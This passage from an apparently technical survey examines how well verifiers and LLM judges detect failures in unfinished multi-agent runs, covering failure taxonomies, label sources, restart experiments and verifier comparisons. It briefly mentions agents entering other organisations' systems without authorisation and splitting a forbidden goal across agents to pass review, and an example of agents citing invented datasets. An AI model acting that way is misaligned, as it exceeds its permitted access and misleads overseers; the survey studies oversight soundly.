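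A false bug report may hardly lower the prefix value if the corrector is still likely to give the right answer, but later agents can also ruin good work. Liu and colleagues tested four models without the new training, and for three of them, adding a verifier and a corrector gave lower accuracy than the solver alone. The largest drop on the AIME problems was from 73.5 to 69.7 percent. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which a solver correctly calculated an electric field of 1,500 newtons per coulomb. An evaluator rejected the calculation, a critic misread the earlier discussion, and the team's final answer was 300. A one-line check, substituting the given force and charge into the formula, would have exposed the error. A verifier that approved the solver's calculation would have been correct, but its approval would not have warned anyone that the run would later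 fail.

Later agents repair errors often enough that any alarm risks interrupting runs that would have succeeded. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 3,211 failed debates among language-model agents with 500 successful ones. A model that did not know the outcomes found at least one error in 91.2 percent of the successful debates. An alarm that went off at every such error would have interrupted about nine in ten of them.

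Reasoning errors appeared in 35 percent of both successful and failed debates, and errors in using tools or evidence appeared in 39 percent of successful debates and 38 percent of failed ones. Two other kinds of error were much more common in failed debates. Failure to recover from an error appeared in 37 percent of successful debates and 94 percent of failed ones, and a wrong framing that persisted through the debate appeared in 8 percent and 60 percent. Some of that contrast may come from the labelling, because the taxonomy's labels for failed debates drew on summaries of how they had failed. The categories also partly build it in, since a debate that ends with the wrong answer has, almost by definition, not recovered. The equal rates of reasoning errors are therefore the more useful result, and they suggest that finding a faulty step early in a debate is a poor guide to how it will end.

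Amplification often began in the second round, when the agents first read each other's answers. Premature agreement then became more frequent, while individual reasoning errors declined. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and the larger teams more often suppressed a correct minority answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another way false confidence arose. Its agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

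Sometimes the last agent hides a breakdown by doing all the work itself. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) describe a validator that ignored the preceding agent's message and solved the problem again. They studied systems whose roles and connections an algorithm had optimised for one subject, then applied them to others. On science questions, a system optimised on legal questions reached 41.8 percent accuracy, compared with 38.9 percent for one optimised on science. But its score for keeping to the assigned roles, which compares the wording of each agent's output with its role and with the other agents' outputs, fell to 22 percent of its value on legal questions.

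Similar wording is a crude measure of teamwork, and So and colleagues do not claim that every such success lacks real teamwork. But if the final agent does ignore its inputs, even a careful assessment of those inputs gives the overseer almost no information about the outcome. The team may also fail on problems that the final agent cannot solve alone.

### Steps that are wrong only together

Suppose three purchasing agents share a budget of €2,000, and each may spend up to €1,000. If each spends €900, every purchase is within its agent's limit, but the total of €2,700 exceeds the budget. A verifier that scores each purchase using only the context of the agent that made it cannot find the violation, however accurate it is.

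Software teams meet the same problem when one programmer renames a function while another adds a call to it under the old name. Each edit works in its author's copy, but the merged program fails. Duplicated work is a milder problem. Two agents may each sensibly search the same ten pages, and the waste shows only when someone compares their records. A forbidden goal can also get past review when the work is split, so that one agent collects the addresses of a company's servers, another writes a script and a third runs it. The incidents of 2026, in which agents entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, make this a practical concern.

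*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking the components cannot replace checking the system, because interactions can cause accidents even when every component works as designed. Shekkizhar and colleagues measured an example in contract negotiations they ran. In 73 of 175 valid agreements, buyer and seller correctly filed matching contracts, but the combination of terms they had reached was faulty because other terms could have made at least one of them better off without harming the other.

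The best-known attempt to classify failures of multi-agent systems is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They derived it from a close analysis of 150 runs, and then used a language model to label a collection of more than 1,600 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. The taxonomy has 14 types of failure in three categories:

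- system design, with five types, such as departing from the task's requirements or not recognising when to stop;
- misalignment between agents, with six types, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's input;
- task verification, with three types: stopping too early, skipping checks and checking incorrectly.

Nine of the 14 types concern coordination or verification, though a single agent can also commit some of them, such as drifting from the goal.

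How often each type of error occurs depends heavily on the systems and on who labels the errors. Qiao and colleagues used a model to convert the error labels in two other collections to MAST's types. Coordination and verification errors made up 65 percent of the 1,516 errors in one collection and 48 percent of the 849 in the other. So and colleagues studied 100 logs from adaptive systems, where 59.1 percent of errors belonged to six types related to roles or connections, again according to a model. Pitre and colleagues used their own taxonomy and found failures to recover in 94.9 percent of their failed debates and failures to reach agreement in 83.4 percent; the figures overlap because one debate can have several labels. People who labelled 200 of the failed debates mostly agreed with the automatic labels, so this count is better checked than the other newer ones, but it covers only debates.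 MAST's own frequencies describe frameworks from 2025 and earlier, and none of these figures should be used as a base rate for a different system.

Qiao and colleagues tested language-model verifiers on errors of this kind. They gave the verifiers 600 complete runs and asked which of MAST's 14 types of error had occurred and which agent was responsible. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that were reported. Among models without special training, GPT-4.1 did best at naming both the agent and the error, but it scored only 7.6. A smaller model fine-tuned on labelled runs scored 12.2.

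The VerifyMAS method first checks whether each type of error occurred anywhere in the run, and only then which agent committed it. With it, untrained models scored between 25 and 28 for the type of error alone. A program that always answered "yes" for all 14 error types would score higher, at about 31, if the errors in each run (about 2.6 on average in the full collection) were all of different types.

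The closest test of the joint problem in *VerifyMAS* separates errors visible in one agent's behaviour from those that require the whole run. Starting from the type of error improved on methods that examined the agents one at a time, most of all for the second group. That group includes not only joint failures but any error that depends on the task's goal or on distant steps. Long records and a lack of training on multi-agent runs may explain part of the low scores, and models newer than GPT-4.1 may do better. But the verifiers in this test could read each run to its end, while an overseer who wants to intervene has only the steps taken so far.

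## Establishing the true state of an unfinished run

Testing a verifier on unfinished runs requires knowing the right verdict at each prefix. A program or a reference answer can often show whether a finished run succeeded, but nothing comparable exists for the solar run at step four. Researchers have labeled prefixes in five ways, and the resulting labels mean different things.

| Source of the label | What it measures | What it costs |
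|---|---|---|
| The final outcome, copied to every prefix | Whether this particular run happened to succeed | Nothing beyond the run itself |
| An error that a program inserts into a good run | Whether a known step is wrong | An environment that can be reset, and rules for making realistic errors |
| People who read the run and mark steps | Whether a step looks wrong to an informed reader | Hours of skilled reading |
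| A vote among LLM judges | Whether several models blame the same step | Usually cents per run |
| Repeated continuations from the prefix | The prefix value for these agents | Hundreds of partial runs, and an environment that can be restored exactly |

Only repeated continuations measure a run's prospects directly. They are also by far the most expensive, so most datasets rely on the other sources.

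### Copied outcomes and inserted errors

In the invented bug repair described earlier, the team failed, so copying the outcome labels every prefix "fail", even the one after the tester had pointed to the right module, when the team's chance of success was back at 45 percent. The label is fair on average, because 45 percent of runs that reach such a prefix would succeed and get the opposite label, but for a single prefix it reflects only one random outcome. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a predictor in this way on agent runs cut at random points, and lets it abstain while a prefix contains no sign of the outcome. Copied labels also make a dataset look larger than it is. Forty prefixes from one run share one outcome, so 40,000 labelled prefixes may contain only 1,000 independent results.

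Inserting an error into a correct run makes it certain which step is wrong. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk with a scripted agent that always follows the procedure. A program then changed one step of a correct run, for example by issuing a refund without the eligibility check, and re-executed the rest. This produced 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 clean ones, without annotators.

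Each faulty run has a clean twin. In four categories of fault, the final reply was identical in both runs, so a judge that read only the customer's request and the reply could not have detected the fault. It still flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faults in these categories, and it flagged the clean twins just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the clean twins from the flag rate on the faults. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the clean runs.

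This clean result may not hold for errors that agents make on their own. In 75 of the faulty runs, the program changed the refund but left the reply stating the authorised amount, and this mismatch gave a judge that read the steps a second clue. A real agent on the same desk stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 of its refund replies.

Inserting an error also doesn't guarantee that the run will fail, since later agents may repair it. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) inserts errors into successful multi-agent runs, lets the team continue, and discards the runs where it recovers. In the rest, it treats the inserted step as decisive. A single failed continuation is weak evidence that the inserted step was decisive. An error that the team would recover from 60 percent of the time still has a 40 percent chance of entering the dataset as decisive.

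### Which step is the decisive error?

The decisive error is the step held responsible for a run's failure, because correcting it would have led to success. That sounds precise until someone tries to apply it. *AgentForesight* gives both a formula and an explanation in prose. In slightly simplified notation, the formula for the decisive step k* of a failed run is

k* = min{k : there is a correct turn at step k after which some continuation by the same system succeeds}.

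The prose describes k* as the earliest step whose error "cannot be recovered by any downstream rollout" (continuation), which concerns what is impossible without a correction. The formula concerns what is possible after one, and the two give different steps in the invented bug repair.

| Rule | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, taken literally | 1 | The team solves this task in 70 percent of attempts, so some correct first step leads to success |
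| Formula, counting only steps that contain a mistake | 2 | The analyst's wrong diagnosis is the first mistake, and success is possible after correcting it |
| Prose explanation | 5 | Some continuations still succeed until the programmer submits the faulty repair |

The literal formula picks the first step of any failed run on a task that the team can sometimes solve, which can't be the intention. Requiring the step to be an actual mistake fixes that, but the formula then picks the first correctable mistake, even if the team later had a good chance of repairing it. The difference matters for judging alarms, because a warning at step 2 is on time under the repaired formula but three steps early under the prose definition. The dataset's labels come from inserted errors and judges' votes, so they may not exactly match either definition.

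A real run shows a further problem with the prose. Shen and colleagues restarted a single coding agent from points along a failed attempt to fix a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. After step 5, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6 the agent turned to the wrong part of the code, and from there 0 of 32 succeeded. Two of the agent's eight original attempts at the task had succeeded, so the literal formula gives step 1, while the prose seems to point to step 6. But 1 of 16 continuations from step 17 of the same failed run succeeded, so recovery from step 6 was unlikely but possible. No number of failed continuations can prove that none would succeed, which is why the point of no return uses a small threshold instead of zero.

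Other datasets assign blame differently when one agent is supposed to check another. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) attributes a failure to the earliest step whose error causes it. If the reviewer in the solar run approves the wrong winner, that step is still the searcher's. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would attribute the failure to the reviewer, because the run could still recover until the agent responsible for checking failed to check. By that definition, the solar run at step four contains no decisive error yet, and an alarm about the capacity table would count as premature.

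### How far people and judges agree

In 2025, researchers began to measure how well automated methods can identify what caused a multi-agent system to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failures from 127 multi-agent systems, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best of the three automated methods tested identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent.

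Some of that difficulty came from the records, because Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen and colleagues examined its 184 failures and concluded that in at least 21 percent, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a record. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, also contains the agents' inputs and a description of the system. It covers 220 failed runs, 176 from two multi-agent systems and the rest from a single coding agent. The best method that only read the records named the right agent in 65.9 percent of cases and the right step in 30.3 percent. Accuracy on steps fell to about 17 percent without the inputs and the system description, and rose to 33.3 percent when the method could also rerun the system from suspicious steps. These methods also received the task's correct answer, which an overseer of a live run does not have. Without that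 answer, accuracy on steps fell from 30.3 to 26.1 percent.

The labels that verifiers try to match are themselves uncertain. Before discussing difficult cases, TraceElephant's annotators reached an agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) found much less agreement on long agent runs. Two annotators chose the same step in 40.3 percent of comparisons, and in 38.1 percent their choices were more than 20 steps apart. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.674 on a set of coding runs, after excluding 24 of the 110 runs because no two of the three annotators had picked the same step. Excluding these runs makes the labels more consistent, but it probably also removes the runs on which verifiers would do worst.

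Reading runs is also slow. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), the average failed run of a search agent contained 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, about as much text as a short novel. The team had a language model flag suspicious passages, and then one person checked each run. This reduces the human work, but with only one reader per run, agreement between readers can't be measured.

People agree more when they label every step instead of choosing one. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected 1,000 complete runs by single agents on question answering, web research and tool use. Annotators marked each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. Once an agent made a mistake, every step that depended on it also counted as wrong until the agent corrected it. Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1 percent of steps. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

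κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each expert had assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Fan and colleagues report κ = 0.767, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 53 percent agreement.

This is a good result, but the runs were short, averaging 8.5 steps, and the experts could consult official solutions and the labels of three language models. They don't seem to have copied the models, since the final labels matched each model's on only 66.9 to 72.1 percent of steps. Even with high agreement per step, experts can often disagree somewhere in a run. If disagreements were independent across steps, two experts who agree on 89.1 percent of steps would agree on every step of an 8.5-step run only about 37 percent of the time.

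Agreement falls again when people judge the quality of a whole run. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, external annotators judged 106 finished runs in which a single agent operated a web browser. Kappa between annotators was 0.53 to 0.57 on whether the agent had met the user's goal, but only 0.36 to 0.45 on how well it had carried out the task. Against the human labels, the paper's verifier reached 0.58 on outcome and 0.43 on process, about the same as the agreement between annotators. Matching that level on process is a modest achievement, because the annotators often disagreed.

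The annotators then read the verifier's reasons and changed 16.6 percent of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. The paper attributes this to failures that the verifier found and the annotators had missed. Some annotators may have just deferred to the verifier, but if the paper is right, human annotators label too many agent runs as successes, and a strict verifier will look worse than it is when tested against their labels.

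LLM judges disagree about as much as people do. *ReCast* (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to name the root cause of each of 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs (51 percent), two agreed on another 346, and people had to decide the remaining 384. A majority vote is useful only if the judges make different mistakes. When Shen and colleagues compared judges on 57 coding runs, two closely related models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, gave the same answer on 52, so counting them as separate votes would mostly count one opinion twice. GPT-5.5 and the older o3 gave the same answer on 21 runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5 and o3 all agreed on only 3.

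### Restarting an agent to measure its chances

Shen and colleagues measured the prefix value directly to find out whether such labels show where a run was lost. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports in which a project's tests decide whether a repair works. A single agent attempted each task eight times. The larger of their two agents solved 77 of the 150 tasks on every attempt and 28 on none. They took failed runs only from the 21 tasks that it solved between two and six times, because on those tasks the agent had a real chance of success that it could lose.

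The agent worked in a container, an isolated software environment that can be recreated from a saved image. To rebuild the state after a given step, the researchers opened a fresh container and reran the recorded commands in order. After each command, they compared the output, return code and changed files with the record. They ignored differences that 26 fixed rules identified as harmless, such as timestamps and temporary file paths. If they found any other mismatch, they excluded the whole run, because continuations from a different state would reflect a different history.

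Of 94 runs, 70 (74 percent) passed. Most of the others printed something that changes between executions, such as a random token or the order of items in an unordered collection. After replacements, the study included 47 failed runs of the larger agent.

For each continuation, the agent received the recorded messages up to the chosen step, the remaining part of its 100-step budget and a new random seed. Sampling every step thoroughly would have cost too much, so the number of continuations depended on what earlier ones had shown:

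1. Run 8 continuations from every fifth step up to step 50 and every tenth step after that.
2. Where two neighbouring estimates differ by at least 0.25, sample between them until the drop lies between consecutive steps.
3. Raise both ends of the largest drop found this way to 32 continuations.
4. Look for the point of no return, starting from the first sampled step with no successes, with up to 24 continuations per step.
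5. Run at least 16 continuations just before and just after each step that an LLM judge had labelled as the mistake.

This came to about 331 continuations per failed run and 15,576 in total. About 55 per run served only to test the judges' labels. By comparison, the judge calls in this part of the study cost 53 dollars in total.

Step 4 needs a rule for deciding when the chance of success is small enough. If n continuations all fail, the one-sided 95 percent Wilson upper bound on the prefix value is

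U = z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.645.

For n = 16, this gives 2.706/18.706, or about 0.145, just under the study's threshold of 0.15. Fifteen failures would not be enough. With 24 failures and no successes, the bound is about 0.10, but one success in 24 attempts raises it to about 0.17, so the step no longer qualifies.

Wilson's approximation somewhat understates the uncertainty when there are no successes. If the true value is 0.15, all 16 continuations fail with probability 0.85¹⁶, or 7.4 percent, which is more than the nominal 5 percent. An exact calculation gives a minimum of 19 failures in a row. The study's larger sample of 24 is a sensible choice because it lowers the probability to about 2 percent.

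The certificate also does not establish everything that defines a point of no return, which requires V to stay low at every later step. The sampling schedule checks for an earlier qualifying step but does not certify all the later ones. In the Matplotlib run, the schedule put the point of no return at step 6. Later, 1 of 16 continuations succeeded, which gives an upper bound of about 0.24, so the sample was too small to confirm that V had stayed below 0.15.

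*RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, also restores saved states and runs repeated continuations. Because it runs only a few from each state, it replaces the raw success rate with the lower quartile of the rates that fit the data. A low estimate is cautious when judging whether an intervention would work, but declaring a run lost calls for an upper bound, because a low estimate could make a recoverable run look lost.

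### Where the judges' labels fell

GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3 each judged the 47 failed runs using the rubric from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a project in which people mark the first mistake in long agent runs. Under this rubric, an error must be wrong given what the agent knew at the time and must contribute directly to the failure. The judges could also answer that a run contained no mistake, and they did so in 26 of the 188 judgments.

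Only 7 of the 188 answers matched the step with the largest measured drop in V. Another 67 were earlier and 88 were later, including 43 after the point of no return. The four judges had labelled 95 different steps that Shen and colleagues could test directly. The agent's success rate did not fall at 64 of these steps, fell by less than 0.2 at 27, and fell by more at only 4.

In the Matplotlib run, three judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis, and o3 chose step 49, a test run that passed. The measured drop came at step 6, when the agent searched for a file. Similarly, most of the largest drops happened while the agent was reading code, and in 35 of the 47 runs they came at or before its first edit. The judges more often picked an edit, where the wrong idea becomes visible.

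Both results need some allowance for noise. If a labelled step really lowers V from 0.4 to 0.3, an estimate from 16 continuations on each side would still show no drop about a third of the time. The largest drop is also hard to locate. When the researchers simulated their own procedure on the measured curves, it found exactly the right step in only 28 percent of trials, so even a perfect judge would often have disagreed with the measurement. But 7 of 188 is less than 4 percent, and noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

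The more fundamental difficulty is that many failures have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chances of success fell gradually, and no step accounted for half or more of the loss. If a rubric requires a grader to name one decisive step, the grader will name one even in runs like these.

The judges also read 10 successful runs without knowing the outcomes. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in 8 of them, GPT-5.5 in 4 and o3 in 3. The rubric counts a mistake as an error only if it contributes to a failure, so all of these reports were false alarms, even if the agent did make a mistake and recover.

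A human annotator with a background in software engineering, given 30 of the failed runs and the same 10 successful ones, made that mistake much less often, flagging only one success. The annotator was less successful at locating the loss. Of the 23 labels the annotator placed on failed runs, 2 fell on the largest drop and 10 came after the point of no return. V did not fall at 5 of the 10 labels that the researchers could test. Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same pages, flagged none of the successful runs and chose the same answer as the annotator on 15 of the 30 failed ones. The study had only one human annotator, so it could not measure how much two people would have differed.

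The smaller agent gave similar results on 60 failed runs and 20,720 continuations. The judges named the decisive step in 14 of 240 answers. V did not fall at 63 percent of the labels tested. Both GPT-6 judges flagged all 10 successful runs.

The labels can still help someone fix an agent's reasoning, since that person may learn more from the step where the agent states the wrong diagnosis than from a harmless file search two minutes earlier. But the labels are a poor standard for testing a verifier that is supposed to forecast success.

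### What the measurements were worth

A better estimate of V should lead to better decisions about when to restart. Shen and colleagues tested this by finding, for each failed run, the first step at which restarting with the remaining budget was worth at least 0.10 more than continuing. On the measured curves, restarting at that step raised the expected success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting wherever a judge flagged a mistake lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08, because this interrupted successful runs and often came too late in failing ones.

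These figures come from calculations on existing runs, and the comparison favours the measured values because it assumes that a system using them would never restart a run that was going to succeed, although the researchers had measured curves only for failed runs. They also carried out eight real restarts for each of the 30 runs that had a suitable restart point. Of these 240 attempts, 39 percent succeeded, compared with the 45 percent the calculation had predicted. Continuing would have succeeded about 26 percent of the time. For the smaller agent, the calculated gain was only 0.05, since a fresh start does little to help an agent that usually fails.

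A live overseer could not have found these restart points in time anyway, because finding them takes hundreds of continuations. That many is reasonable for building a test set for verifiers, but far too many for deciding whether to stop one coding run.

### Replay with several agents

The study tested two agents, each working alone and both built on models from the same family, on one coding benchmark in containers with no network connection. Each of these conditions made replay easier, yet 26 percent of runs still failed the check. If four agents each had a separate log, and each log independently had a 74 percent chance of replaying exactly, all four would do so in only 30 percent of runs. Independence is assumed here for illustration, but more logs do mean more opportunities for a mismatch.

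Replay works well enough when the agents take turns. *StateGuard* (2026) uses it with a manager and a worker that analyse data. The method re-executes a successful run up to a chosen step, replaces one of the worker's actions with a faulty one, then lets both agents continue freely. As in the coding study, the result is invalid if the replay differs from the original run before that step. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that a coding agent's state can be rebuilt by re-executing saved steps instead of storing snapshots. This saves space but repeats the work every time the state is rebuilt.

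A list of commands is not enough to restore the state of agents that work at the same time. If two agents edit the same file, the result may depend on which one saved it last, and the logs may not show the order. The restored state must also be a consistent cut that includes every agent's context, the shared files and any messages in transit. An agent that was halfway through a long model call must either restart the call or wait for it to finish, and either choice can change what the other agents do next.

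Forcing the agents to take turns would solve much of this, but it could change the system. A lead agent that would otherwise submit its report before a slow agent replies might wait for the reply in the replay, and the measured V would then be too high.

Live services also make a run harder to continue. If the searcher in the solar run reads a web page, a researcher can save the page and show it again when replaying the prefix. In a continuation, however, the searcher may request pages that nobody saved, and their contents may have changed since the original run. A continuation that sends an email or places an order has real effects, so researchers can't run it 300 times. Shen and colleagues used fixed copies of openly available models, but a company that calls somebody else's model over the internet may find that it has been updated or withdrawn.

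For some tasks, a frozen copy of the outside world is good enough. Fan and colleagues gave their question-answering agents a search tool over a frozen copy of Wikipedia, so the same query could return the same documents every time. Their web-research agents still used live search. For a system that negotiates with customers or trades with other companies' agents, the copy would have to include simulated customers or agents, and the prefix value would depend on how closely they matched the real ones.

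## Choosing an existing verifier, its timing and its context

Few teams can generate hundreds of continuations per run, so most will begin with an existing verifier. They must still decide which kind to use, how often to call it and how much of the record to show it. Venkataramani and colleagues compared these options across six multi-agent systems. In their ICML 2026 paper, they concluded that effective process verification for such systems remains an open challenge, which they attributed to the difficulty of judging partial runs. Their results are a good guide to choosing a verifier but support that explanation less well than the paper suggests.

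### How the comparison worked

Three of the six systems use a fixed design. In each of Debate's three rounds, two agents answer the question, read each other's answers and revise their own. AFlow and ADAS search beforehand for a design that does well on a fifth of the questions, then apply it to the rest. The other three adapt their design to each question. DyLAN can change which of its four agents take part from round to round, MaAS selects a design from a large pool, and MAS-Zero has a model write the code for a new system. All the agents ran on GPT-5-mini. The questions came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions (30 each) and from a 103-question part of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Most of the GAIA questions require a web search or another tool.

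At each checkpoint, the system produced three candidates for the next piece of work, a verifier ranked them, and the system continued from the top one. Checkpoints came either after every agent call or after every iteration, which is a full round or pass of the system. The verifiers were GPT-5-mini as an LLM judge, an 8-billion-parameter outcome reward model, and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on mathematics solutions. Venkataramani and colleagues ran each combination three times. The table gives a few of the average accuracies, in percent.

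| System and questions | Verifier | Checkpoint | Without verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, AIME 2024 | LLM judge | Each agent call | 74.13 | 81.11 |
| Debate, AIME 2024 | LLM judge | Each iteration | 74.13 | 72.67 |
| MaAS, GAIA | LLM judge | Each iteration | 20.97 | 31.21 |
| MAS-Zero, AIME 2025 | Process reward model | Each agent call | 35.56 | 20.00 |
| DyLAN, GAIA | Process reward model | Each iteration | 19.37 | 9.70 |

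Six systems, three sets of questions and two kinds of checkpoint make 36 settings. The judge did better than both reward models in 24 settings, once by only a hundredth of a point. When the published figures are averaged over all 36 settings, the judge raised accuracy by 4.1 points and the outcome reward model by 1.4, while the process reward model lowered it by 1.5. The judge improved on the plain system in 29 settings, the outcome reward model in 22 and the process reward model in 16.

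Venkataramani and colleagues blame the reward models' training, which included no multi-agent runs. They say they knew of no existing verifier trained on such runs, although Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025) had trained one in *MASPRM*, and *AgentForesight* added another in 2026. The explanation is plausible, but the process reward model lowered accuracy even on mathematics, its own subject, by about 1.5 points, compared with 1.3 on GAIA. Its size may be part of the problem, since it had 7 billion parameters and was ranking the work of a much stronger model. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the kind of verifier from the effect of its ability.

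Among the judges, ability made less difference. With checks after every agent call, results were about 1.9 points lower on average with the older and weaker GPT-4o-mini than with GPT-5-mini. They were about 0.8 points higher with FARE-20B, a smaller model further trained as a judge, than with GPT-5-mini, and FARE-20B was the best of the three in 10 of 18 settings. Venkataramani and colleagues infer that checking a multi-agent run takes less ability than producing one. The gaps might also be small because the three candidates a judge chose from were similar, so the choice seldom mattered.

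### How often to check

Neither checking after each agent call nor checking after each iteration was better in every case. The judge raised scores by an average of 4.9 points when it checked after each call and 3.3 points when it checked after each iteration. The paper says that Debate and MAS-Zero benefit more consistently from iteration checks, especially with the judge. But on the 2025 AIME questions, the judge's iteration checks lowered Debate's score from 61.9 to 53.3 percent and MAS-Zero's from 35.6 to 27.8, while its checks after each call raised both. With so few questions, advice about timing may not hold even from one year's exam to the next.

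Frequent checks also take more compute. MAS-Zero averages 21.6 steps per question, so sampling three candidates per step requires about 65 generations and 22 rankings. Checking once per iteration requires only one ranking per iteration, but the system has to run the whole iteration three times.

In the solar run, a check after each call would compare three versions of the capacity table before the writer used any of them. If only one version gave the total capacity ever installed, its disagreement with the other two might expose the mistake. A check after the full pass would compare three reports, in which the same mistake could be much harder to find.

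### How much of the record to show

In a further test, the judge ranked candidates after each agent call using one of four contexts: the current step alone, the current step with the full history, the current step with a summary of the history, or a summary of both. On mathematics, excluding Debate, for which the paper reports identical figures, the judge did better with the current step alone than with the full history in 9 of 10 comparisons. The average difference was 3.8 points. On GAIA, the judge did about equally well with either.

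Summarising everything had opposite effects on the two kinds of task. Compared with using the full history, it raised accuracy on mathematics by an average of 1.9 points, but the whole gain came from the 2025 questions. On GAIA it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, and five of the six systems did worse. Venkataramani and colleagues suggest that summaries lose details needed to check searches and retrieved facts. Their instructions to the summariser may have made this worse, because they required it to keep every logical step and derivation but included nothing about sources or search results. A summary of the solar run that kept the reasoning and the final table could easily omit the column heading "cumulative capacity", which is the only sign of the error.

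The summaries also scored 1.3 points lower on average in mathematics than the current step alone. The paper's figures conflict on whether the summaries use fewer tokens. One table lists 467 tokens per question for DyLAN's summaries and 1,197 for the current step alone, while in another the summaries use 23.5 percent more.

### Does this show that partial runs are hard to judge?

Venkataramani and colleagues measured how often the systems got the final answer right, not how often the verifier ranked the candidates correctly. Final accuracy can be a poor guide to ranking accuracy. For example, if three drafts of a step lead to success with probabilities 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, a verifier that ranks them perfectly improves on a random choice by only one percentage point.

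A drop in accuracy is more informative about a verifier than the lack of a gain. Picking one of the three candidates at random would give the same expected accuracy as generating only one, so a verifier that reliably lowers accuracy must be choosing worse than chance. The process reward model probably did this with DyLAN on GAIA, where accuracy fell by almost 10 points, far more than the variation between repeats (a standard deviation of about 1 point). This is good evidence against using that model for web research, but much weaker evidence about judging partial runs in general.

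Most of the other differences are harder to interpret because there were so few questions. The standard error of an accuracy p measured once on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 8.4 points for p = 0.7 and n = 30. Repeating the runs reduces the part that comes from the agents' randomness but not the part that comes from the choice of questions. Comparing systems on the same questions removes some of the second part too, so 8.4 points overstates the uncertainty of a difference. Still, Debate's gain of 7 points amounts to about two more correct answers per run. AFlow, ADAS and MaAS set aside a fifth of the questions for tuning, which leaves 24 on each exam, so a single answer is worth 4.2 points. For ADAS on the 2024 questions, the judge's average gain of 10.8 points came with a standard deviation between runs of 12.8.

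The three verifiers give 108 comparisons with the plain systems, so some large differences would appear by chance. The judge's gains in 29 of 36 settings are better evidence than any single figure, but these 36 comparisons are not independent, because each plain result is the baseline for two of them.

The plain systems also generated only one candidate for each piece of work, while the systems with verification generated three. A fairer comparison would run the plain system three times and take a majority vote. Majority voting beat all three process reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained for mathematics, so it might well match the judge here. Venkataramani and colleagues do report how often at least one of three plain runs was right, and for some systems the best setup with a verifier beat that rate. But they picked that setup from several after seeing its results on the same questions,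 which favours it.

When a plain system had failed a question three times, adding verification rarely led it to answer correctly all three times. The paper treats such questions as fundamentally unsolvable for the system, but three failures are weak evidence of that. A system with a 20 percent chance on a question fails three times in a row 51 percent of the time, and then gets at least one of its next three attempts right 49 percent of the time without verification. Some of the questions that improved to one or two correct answers may therefore have done so by luck. Verification is still limited by what the system can produce, because a verifier can't choose an answer that no agent has produced. If each complete attempt has a 5 percent chance of being right, three attempts include a right one only 14 percent of the time.

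### Questions and checkpoints that assume a finished answer

The judge's instructions are another reason for doubt, because they don't mention that the work may be unfinished or that other agents will act later. They tell the judge to rank "responses" to the user's question by the correctness of the final answer, the quality of the reasoning, completeness and consistency. A searcher's table may score badly as a complete response even if it is exactly what the writer needs.

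The judge sometimes ranked unfinished work sensibly anyway. In one mathematics problem, the task was to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. None of the three candidates had reached the answer. The judge solved the problem itself, then preferred a candidate that had counted the sets correctly for each prime factor and noted that the two counts still had to be combined. This ranking depended on the judge being able to finish the problem, which it can't do when the answer is on a website it has not visited.

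In one GAIA example, the agents had to find which country's flag appeared beside an entry in a library catalogue that blocked automated access. One candidate admitted that it could not find the answer. The other two named Switzerland, citing unspecified datasets that supposedly contained the question. The correct answer was Guatemala. A judge that follows the printed criteria has little reason to prefer the admission of failure, because it is the least complete response, but it is by far the safest of the three for the next agents to build on.

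At many of the checkpoints, the judge chose among finished runs, not partial ones. For iteration checks on AFlow, the code printed in the paper runs the whole workflow three times, from the candidate solutions to the final number, and gives the judge all three traces with their final answers. The main experiment allowed MAS-Zero only one iteration, so an iteration check there presumably also chose among finished runs.

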